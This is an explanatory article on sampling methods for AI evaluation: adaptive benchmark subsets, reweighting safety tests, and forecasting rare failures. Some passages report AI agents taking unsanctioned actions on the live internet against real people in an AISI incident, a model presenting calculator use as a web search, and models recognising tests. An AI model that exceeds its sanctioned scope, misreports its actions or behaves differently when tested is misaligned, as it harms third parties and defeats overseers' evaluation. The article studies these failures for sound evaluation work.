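| Model's ability | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The information is greatest when ability equals difficulty. Models with abilities of 3 and 4 will both almost certainly get this question right, so a right answer does little to distinguish them. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability is roughly one over the square root of the total. Twenty-five such questions give a standard error of 0.2 for a model with an ability of 1, but it takes about 354 to reach the same precision for a model with an ability of 3.

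Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. A question with a discrimination of 0.5 has information of at most 0.06, so it takes 16 such questions to match one well-placed question with a discrimination of 2.

The factor P(1 − P) is the variance of the score on the question, so the formula favours unpredictable questions, much as Neyman's allocation does. But Neyman's allocation still takes some questions from every group and weights them. A test of only the most informative questions in the exam bank would contain mostly medium ones, and its plain average would be about 60% instead of 76%. To estimate accuracy on the whole bank, the analyst has to use the fitted formula to compute P for every question she didn't ask, so most of the final figure comes from the formula.

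### Fixed, adaptive and content-based tests

Early methods for language models used one fixed subset of questions for every model. Anchor Points (Rajan Vivek and colleagues, 2024) groups questions by how earlier models behaved on them. The evaluator runs one question from each group and weights it by the group's size. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues also tried grouping questions by their fitted item response parameters, and selected 100 questions to stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU. Their average error was under two percentage points. For a model with 70% accuracy, a simple random sample would need about 330 questions to match that.

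A single subset of questions can't suit both weak and strong models, so Hofmann and colleagues developed an adaptive test called Fluid Benchmarking. After each answer, the evaluator re-estimates the model's ability and asks the unused question with the highest Fisher information at that estimate. A right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The researchers fitted the question parameters to the results of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of six benchmarks. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training.

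They report error in ranks instead of percentage points, as the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability.

| Questions | Random, scored by accuracy | Random, scored by ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

More than half of the improvement comes from scoring by ability, which an evaluator can also do with a random sample. Choosing questions adaptively did more to steady the results from one stage of training to the next. With 100 questions, the measure of fluctuation was 6.1 for the adaptive test, 19.8 for random questions and 30.5 for the fixed tinyBenchmarks subset. The adaptive test also avoided mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained an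 average of 0.75 mislabelled ones, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

All these methods need results from many earlier models, which don't exist for a new or private benchmark. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects questions by their content. It uses GPT-4o to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and groups questions with similar ratings. The model being tested answers one question from each group. Its estimated score combines the weighted average of those results with a prediction based on how its success depends on the ratings.

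They tested the method on the 28,659 questions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the 95 most recent of 395 models. The table gives the average error in percentage points. They stratified the random samples by benchmark, with proportional allocation. The third column uses the best estimator from *tinyBenchmarks*.

| Questions | Random | Item response theory | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
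| about 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| about 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| about 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Selection helps with 71 questions, but most of the advantage is gone with 143. The errors in the third column level off at about 2.5 points, which suggests a bias that adding questions does not remove. Another estimator, which relied more heavily on the fitted item response model, had an error of 6.2 points with 71 questions and 8.1 with 573.

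Bean's team also tested Scales++ on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, using six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a random sample. With 2%, the average error was 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 for a random sample, a difference within the margin of error.

### Cutting down safety benchmarks

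In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They scored each response as safe or unsafe, so "ability" means the tendency to respond safely. They took results for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran 29 models themselves on the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP. They repeatedly held out ten models at random, fitted the question parameters to the rest, and compared the ranking of the ten on a small test with their ranking on the full benchmark.

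The next table shows the smallest test on which the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well a random sample of the same size did.

| Benchmark | Models | All questions | Questions used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
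| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 (not reached) | 0.97 |

A fixed subset built with Fisher information did nearly as well as the adaptive test, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 on the first five benchmarks at the same sizes. Random selection did as well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. On AIR-Bench, random samples caught up at around 50 questions. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's small number of highly discriminating questions, which the selection methods soon run out of.

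A correlation can exceed 0.90 even when every model changes rank. If ten models swap places in neighbouring pairs, for example, the correlation is 0.94.

The study measures only rankings, so it can't show how accurately a small test estimates the rate of unsafe responses. That rate may matter more to someone deciding whether to release a model. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and a test of six questions can cover only a few of them. The researchers also dropped every question on which all the models gave the same result. Such questions don't help rank those models, but a new model could fail one that every earlier model had handled safely, and the shortened test would miss that failure.

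### Selection that does no better than chance

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tests two rules for selecting questions against random selection, using results for 12 models on 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. One rule picks the questions with the highest Fisher information at their estimated parameters. The other averages the information over the uncertainty in each question's difficulty. The paper ranks the models on each subset and compares that ranking with the one from all the questions.

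Neither rule reliably beat random picks at any subset size from 50 to 1,000 questions. When models were scored by their accuracy on 200 questions, random picks put about 62 of the 66 pairs of models in the right order, compared with about 51 for the simple rule and about 58 for the averaging rule.

Mandujano Reyes argues that the test was too easy to show the value of selection. The full ranking came from the same fitted model that supplied the question parameters for the subsets, so almost any reasonable subset could recover it. That explains why random picks did so well, but not why the selected questions did worse on the same test. A more likely reason is that a question's information depends on the ability level used to calculate it, so a subset that suits one level may rank models at other levels badly. In the middle of the ability range, 44% of the questions had almost no information,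 and at the top 88% did.

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) tested 18 audio models and found larger benefits from selecting questions, but mostly on small tests. With ten questions, the correlation with the full benchmark score was 0.80 for Anchor Points and 0.56 for random samples. With 200 questions, it was 0.959 for random samples, 0.960 for a method based on item response theory, and 0.977 for the best method, which also used the sound and meaning of each item. Choosing the questions on which past models' scores varied most did much worse, at 0.804. Those questions may have come disproportionately from a few of the 40 tasks.

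### When the new model is better than the old ones

Most of these experiments test a subset of questions on models similar to those used to build it, but developers usually want to test a new, better model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Even for models similar to the earlier ones, a regression fitted on a random sample of questions predicted the missing results better than most methods that select questions carefully. For models stronger than the earlier ones, errors grew markedly, and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample.

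*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found that whether selected questions beat a random sample depended on how the new models compared in ability with those used to build the subset. When subsets were built from the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested on the strongest 30%, all but one of the selection and prediction methods did worse than the average of a random sample. But the main methods were clearly better than random sampling when the old and new models came from the same range of ability.

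The subset fails because it depends on the failure patterns of past models. Suppose half of the exam bank's 3,000 medium questions are algebra and half are geometry, and that past models were either good at both or bad at both. A method that groups questions by past results will put them all in one group, and might represent that group with algebra questions alone. Then a developer trains a new model heavily on algebra, and it gets 90% of the algebra questions right but only 40% of the geometry. Its true accuracy on the medium questions is 65%, but the estimate from the subset is 90%. If its results on the other questions haven't changed, its estimated accuracy on the whole bank will be 85% instead of 77.5%. A random sample avoids this error because about half of its medium questions will be geometry.

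Fitted difficulties have a similar limit at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test will quickly give a stronger model those questions, but their fitted difficulties don't distinguish a slightly harder question from a much harder one. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

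The choice of earlier models matters even when none of them is especially strong. Item response theory assumes that models with better overall performance are more likely to answer each question correctly. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that did not fit this pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.79% of the questions when they used six models from the Qwen2.5 family, and 28.13% when they used six models from several families. A question's parameters therefore reflect both the question and the particular group of models that answered it.

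### Informative samples with known probabilities

An evaluator can favour informative questions while still selecting them at random. In 2021, Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed active testing, which works much like importance sampling. The evaluator uses a predictor that takes little compute to estimate which questions will be most useful, then draws questions one at a time, with higher probabilities for those. Weighting the results removes the bias that the unequal probabilities introduce.

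The weights have to allow for the fact that the pool shrinks with each draw. One estimator for active testing, described in *ProEval* (2026), multiplies the score on the m-th of M questions by

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

and then takes the average. N is the size of the whole pool, and q is the probability with which the evaluator picked that question from the N − m + 1 that remained. If all the remaining questions were equally likely, the second bracket is zero and the weight is 1. For the first of 200 questions from the exam bank, a question with three times the ordinary probability would get a weight of about 0.35, and one with half the ordinary probability a weight of about 1.98. The probabilities can depend on earlier answers, as long as the evaluator records them.

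Ignoring the selection probabilities brings the bias back. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this in a simulation using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users graded each response from a language model. Responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, but the estimates were calculated as if the sample were a simple random one. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

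Active inference, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2024, combines unequal selection probabilities with the difference estimator. It originally used Poisson sampling, so the number of labels was unpredictable, which is inconvenient for anyone with a fixed budget and can add error. If every question in the exam bank had a 2% chance of selection, the sample would contain 200 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate would have a standard error of 6.1 points, compared with 3.0 for a fixed sample of 200. Good predictions would remove most of the extra error, because the difference estimator weights only the prediction errors.

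Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, solve the problem by repeating the Poisson draw until it yields exactly the planned number of items. They first adjust the probabilities so that each item keeps its intended chance of selection even though draws of the wrong size are rejected. They prove that, in large samples, the method never has higher variance than ordinary Poisson sampling. In their experiments, it reduced the RMSE by up to 30% when the predictor was biased and made little difference when the predictor was good.

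Compared with simple random sampling that also used predictions, the fixed-size method lowered the RMSE by about 10% on two opinion-poll questions, 15% on average income in four American states, and 42% on a regression with census data. These are relative efficiencies of about 1.2, 1.4 and 3. But when the researchers distorted a predictor so that it put approval of Donald Trump at 65% instead of the true 30%, the RMSE was 86% higher than with simple random sampling, so a bad predictor can waste most of the labels. None of these tests used an AI benchmark, and the gains for language models could be quite different.

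The benchmark experiments also use the difference estimator, under the name augmented inverse-probability weighting. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, it was the one exception that held up on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues developed a similar method that bases its predictions on the results of past models. It consistently beat the random average, even for stronger models, although the gains were generally modest.

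### Ranking models and estimating error

A small set of selected questions is best suited to ranking many similar models, such as successive versions from one training run. An error that affects all of them equally won't change their order, and the work of fitting the question parameters is spread over many tests. The adaptive method looks strongest when each model is asked fewer than about 50 questions. However, it gives different models different questions, so the evaluator can't use a paired analysis, as they could with a fixed subset, and has to rely on the fitted difficulties to compare the models.

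Selecting questions helps less when two models have similar accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding by Yauney and colleagues that a consistent ranking of two such models requires so many questions that random sampling is competitive with the selection methods. This fits the earlier calculation that comparing models with 80% and 77% accuracy takes about 780 questions, even with pairing.

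Someone estimating how often a model is wrong needs to know each question's probability of being selected, especially if the model is new. With a few hundred labels, a random sample stratified by subject or predicted difficulty is usually good enough. Active testing or active inference is worthwhile when each label is expensive, as with expert graders, and the predictor used to set the selection probabilities has already worked on similar models. If that predictor is badly biased, Skalnes and Oberst recommend simple random sampling or a different predictor.

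A developer who already relies on a selected subset can check it by also grading a random sample of questions whenever they evaluate a much stronger model. In the algebra example, the subset's estimate was 7.5 points too high, which is about two and a half standard errors for a random sample of 200 questions, so the check would usually reveal the error.

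## Safety tests that sample where failures are expected

Safety testers usually care less about a model's average performance than about a few very bad responses, such as usable instructions for a weapon. Even one in a million may be too many, because a chatbot that answers ten million requests a day would then give about ten such responses daily. A tester who grades 1,000 randomly chosen requests has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. Testers therefore use prompts they expect to cause failures, such as requests for dangerous help or tasks that might lead an agent to exceed its instructions.

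The tester also has reason to ignore how common each prompt is. People who want a harmful answer choose their requests deliberately, so a failure that ordinary users almost never trigger can still matter a great deal. Once the tester has found a failure, a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often it occurs. Problems arise when someone mistakes the failure rate on such a test for the rate to expect in use.

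### What a test with no failures rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

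The rule also helps with planning a test. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) generated responses to about 100,000 public conversations. They note that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

The limit applies only to the population from which the trials were drawn. If 300 randomly drawn risky prompts produce no failures, and every other kind of prompt is safer, the failure rate over all use is also below about 1%, and probably far below it. This conclusion depends on the tester correctly identifying which prompts are risky, and the lack of failures is not evidence that she has done so.

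### Raw and reweighted failure rates

Suppose 1% of the prompts a chatbot receives are risky, and it fails on 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain 0.6 failures on average, and 55% of such samples would contain none.

A tester who takes 500 risky prompts and 500 ordinary ones can expect about 25 failures, nearly all from the risky half. She then has plenty of failures to study and a usable estimate of the failure rate on risky prompts, with a standard error of about one percentage point. But her raw failure rate over all 1,000 prompts is 2.5%, about 42 times the true rate across all use. Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias.

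| 1,000 prompts | Expected failures | Raw failure rate | Standard error of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.6 | 0.06% | 0.077 points |
| 500 risky, 500 ordinary | 25 | 2.5% | 0.045 points |
| 180 risky, 820 ordinary | 9 | 0.9% | 0.038 points |

The last row shows Neyman's allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. In this allocation, 82% of the sample comes from ordinary prompts, even though the test is designed around rare failures.

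The half-and-half sample shows why. Ordinary prompts cause only a sixth of all failures but about 95% of the variance of the reweighted estimate. The estimates average 0.06%, the true rate, but hardly any single sample produces that figure. In 95% of such samples, none of the 500 ordinary prompts fails, and the estimate is about 0.05%. In most of the others, exactly one fails, which represents 0.2% of ordinary use and raises the estimate to about 0.25%, four times the true rate.

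If a tester saw no failures on ordinary prompts, the usual standard error would mislead her because it would be calculated as if the failure rate on those prompts were exactly zero. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.6% after 500 ordinary prompts without a failure, which is ten times the true rate for all use. Adding risky prompts can't reduce this uncertainty. She would need about 30,000 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

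She also needs to know how common risky prompts are. If they make up 2% of use instead of 1%, the true rate is 0.11%, and weights based on the 1% share give an estimate little more than half as large. The share could easily change after release, for instance if people learn that a new model is good at a dangerous task.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Importance sampling can in principle estimate the probability of much rarer failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on a simplified version of the problem. They gave random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) to small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often each model would output one particular token next.

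The researchers first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the tokens' true probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to be of much use.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with what they call activation extrapolation. This method fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then uses it to estimate the chance of a value extreme enough to produce the target. One version splits the internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines the observed parts into billions of artificial cases. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by this version of extrapolation. A simpler version barely beat guessing the same constant for every token.

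The experiment is not yet a practical safety test. It covers only single tokens, whereas a harmful response or action usually involves many. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator of a large model wouldn't have. Importance sampling has a further limitation, which is that it must find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but an evaluator can still estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

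#### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used larger models and a different kind of extrapolation. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that produces a refusal in every test run may still have a small chance of producing something harmful, and a count of failures would not show this.

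Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n the score −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n, which would mean that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The values of −ln Q are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold step in rarity multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. Extending the line gives 5.2 for one prompt in 10,000 and 3.9 for one in 100,000, or elicitation probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that 100,000 prompts would probably include one with about a 2% chance of causing harm.

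Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which another model had written. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average miss was a factor of about 50. Some forecasts must therefore have been wrong by a factor of thousands, although most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts and missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation from the ten riskiest prompts.

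Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact piece of text. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

The forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and the test prompts and later prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but they couldn't check this, and they didn't test what happens when attackers change their prompts in response to the model. Their method still has an advantage over searching directly for the worst prompt. As they point out, a search may find a failure too rare ever to occur in use, or miss a common one by trying the wrong prompts.

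### Failure rates in real use and on constructed tests

OpenAI has data on how far a deliberately difficult test can differ from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared failures in ChatGPT conversations with failures on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI had selected from past conversations because they had made earlier models misbehave. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4.

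| Type of disallowed content | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Failure rate on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |

The model's failure rate on the test is about 1,200 times its rate in real use for violence and about 60 times for sexual content. On two other types of content, the model failed in real conversations but on none of the challenging prompts. So no single conversion factor would turn the test results into real rates. The ranking also changes, since failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence in real use but less than half as common on the test. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct the test results because the challenging prompts weren't selected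 with known probabilities.

Data from past releases can partly correct this problem. For each type of content, Williams and colleagues fitted a curve relating three earlier models' test scores to their failure rates in use. For GPT-5.4, the curves predicted 12.1 violent responses per 100,000, close to the actual 13.7, but only 0.7 responses involving non-violent wrongdoing, far below the actual 11.4.

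Their own method takes a random sample of real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next response. It correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half between two releases. The challenging prompts were right in 7 of the 13. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the test could not detect a change.

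Averaged over 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They work at OpenAI and used one of its models to grade all the responses, so any misbehaviour the grader consistently missed would be missing from both the forecasts and the "actual" rates.

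Models can also often recognize constructed tests, a problem that no weighting can fix. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its failure rate on risky test prompts may not match its rate on equally risky prompts from users.

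Ranking models seems easier than estimating their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had another model judge the responses of models from several companies. They compared the ranking this produced with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for constructing high-stakes test scenarios. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree so closely. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also governs dangerous behaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking would be good evidence about rare, serious failures.

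For such failures, even a large random sample of real use is too small. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. This would combine the safety tester's choice of prompts with known probabilities, but they have not yet tried it. There is also little official guidance. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to make test conditions resemble real use, but it does not cover adversarial tests or tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways.

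### Many runs of a few scenarios

AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, so testers often repeat a scenario many times. Treating every run as an independent trial can be a mistake.

Suppose agents break the rules in 80% of runs on one scenario in ten and never on the others, so the true rate is 8%. A tester who runs 122 randomly chosen scenarios once each can expect about ten failures, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If she instead runs two scenarios 61 times each, she has an 81% chance of picking two where agents never break the rules. She would see no failures in 122 runs and, using the rule of three, wrongly conclude that the rate is below 2.5%. If agents do break the rules on one of her two scenarios, she will report a rate of about 40%.

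UK AISI faced this problem when interpreting an incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models on two simulated computer networks a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. If the runs were independent draws from one population, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%.

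However, the runs were not independent, because agents in some runs left instructions and accounts online that agents in later runs found and used. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but stresses that they were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.

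The overall rate also depends on how many runs each model had. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. If all seven models had the same number of runs and each model's rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be 3.4% instead of 8.2%.

Even a small correlation between runs on the same network makes the interval much wider. If the runs had divided evenly between the two networks, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same network, the design effect would be 1 + 60 × 0.1 = 7. The 122 runs would then provide about as much information as 17 independent runs, and the interval would span roughly 2% to 30%. Two networks are too few to estimate that correlation reliably, as are Qiu's two software repositories.

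AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the 10 runs can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. But a single such run shows that the behaviour is possible, which a random sample of everyday requests probably would not have revealed. AISI has responded by tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

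### Checking only the problems that models fail

Evaluators can use the same approach to find faulty benchmark questions, by checking the ones that models get wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software-repair problems. The company chose the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

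At least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82, had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem description. The remaining seven had other flaws.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems examined (59.4%), but the rate across all 500 problems is probably lower. OpenAI picked the 138 because models often failed them, and an unfair test is one reason for failing, so flaws should be more common among them than in the rest of the set. The audit establishes that at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, are flawed. Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 would give 297 flawed problems, including 215 that nobody audited.

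The true share could be higher than 16%, because a model can sometimes pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and that all the leading models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. A model that has memorized the original solution may use the expected function name even if the problem doesn't give it. Some of the 362 unaudited problems may therefore be flawed even though o3 solved them consistently.

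A small random audit of those 362 would narrow the range. If engineers checked 60 of them and found no flaws, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5% for the flawed share of the group, or 18 problems. The flawed share of the whole benchmark would then be between 16% and 20%.

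## Whether the sample changes the weights and importance of features

A test sample with extra failures can also mislead an analyst about what causes the failures. She might conclude that a model's errors depend mostly on prompt length, while a colleague with a different sample from the same set of prompts concludes that they depend mostly on the subject. Their disagreement could be due to chance or to the sample design, depending on what they computed.

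Regressions fitted to different samples can have different weights, but only under certain conditions. Importance scores for a finished model can differ greatly between samples even though the model stays the same. We can't tell from the Koblenz noise surveys how far fitted weights moved between sampling designs, because Staab and colleagues reported coefficients for only one final sample.

### Sampling on the features

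Code the difficulty of the exam questions as 0 for easy, 1 for medium and 2 for hard, and regress the model's score on difficulty. With one feature x, the fitted weight is the slope

β = Cov(x, Z)/Var(x).

The expected results for two of the earlier designs are:

| | Proportional allocation | Equal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of difficulty | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Slope | −0.40 | −0.425 |
| R² | 0.39 | 0.49 |

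In the proportional sample, the model's accuracy falls by 40 points with each step up in difficulty. Equal allocation barely changes that figure, but it raises R² by nearly a quarter, and analysts often read R² as a measure of how much a feature matters.

The slope differs between the two designs only because accuracy doesn't fall in equal steps. It drops 35 points from easy to medium and 50 points from medium to hard, so a sample with more hard questions gives more weight to the steeper drop. If accuracy fell evenly, from 95% to 55% to 15%, the slope would be −0.40 under both designs. R² would still rise, from 0.38 to 0.43, because with one feature it equals β²Var(x)/Var(Z), and equal allocation increases the variance of difficulty by a larger factor than the variance of the scores.

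The same protection applies to logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of success. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, note that when the analyst samples at random within strata defined by the features, the regression's estimates are consistent, meaning that they get arbitrarily close to the true values as the sample grows. This assumes that the regression has the right form and includes the features used to define the strata.

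Sampling on a feature does change the noise. The standard error of a slope is roughly

SE = σ/(s√n),

where σ is the typical distance of the outcomes from the fitted line and s is the standard deviation of the feature. Doubling the spread of the feature therefore reduces the noise as much as quadrupling the number of items.

With 200 exam questions, the slope has a standard error of about 0.033 under proportional allocation and 0.023 under equal allocation, after allowing for the different variances in the three groups of questions. A proportional sample would need about 430 questions to estimate the slope as precisely as the equal one. Equal allocation was slightly worse for estimating overall accuracy, so an evaluator who wants both figures has to decide which matters more. Using 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones would reduce the slope's standard error to 0.019, but without medium questions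 she could not detect the bend in the line.

### Sampling on the outcome

An analyst studying failures may instead choose questions according to whether the model got them right. Suppose she keeps all 2,400 questions in the bank that the model got wrong and a random third of the 7,600 it got right.

| Difficulty | Accuracy in the bank | Accuracy in her sample | Log-odds in the bank | Log-odds in her sample |
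|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.85 |
| Medium | 60% | 33% | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Hard | 10% | 4% | −2.20 | −3.30 |

The slope of an ordinary linear regression changes from −0.40 to −0.43. Keeping only one in twenty of the right answers would make it −0.22, so the bias can go in either direction.

The log-odds are more orderly. They fall by 1.10, which is ln 3, at every level of difficulty. To see why, suppose the true log-odds are α + βx, and the analyst keeps right answers at a rate r₁ and wrong answers at a rate r₀. At every value of x, the ratio of right to wrong answers is multiplied by r₁/r₀, so

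log-odds in the sample = α + ln(r₁/r₀) + βx.

Sampling successes at one third the rate of failures lowers the intercept by ln 3 but does not change β. The analyst can recover the original intercept by adding ln 3. In the exam bank, the logistic slope is about −2.56 for all the questions and −2.55 for her sample. The slopes differ slightly because the bank's log-odds are not quite on a straight line.

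Medical researchers call this a case-control design and use it to study rare diseases without following huge numbers of healthy people. *Surprise sampling* (2020) credits Anderson (1972) and Prentice and Pyke (1979) with showing that a correctly specified logistic model gives consistent estimates after a simple adjustment.

King and Zeng recommend the design for political science. Their data set on wars has 303,814 observations, each covering a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of them record a war. The wars provide most of the information, so a researcher who collects every war and a small random sample of peaceful pairs loses little precision. King and Zeng estimate that this could save up to 99% of the data-collection costs that aren't fixed.

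They also warn against accidentally selecting on the features. For example, someone might compare all the liver-cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care, so the comparison mixes the causes of cancer with the causes of going to hospital.

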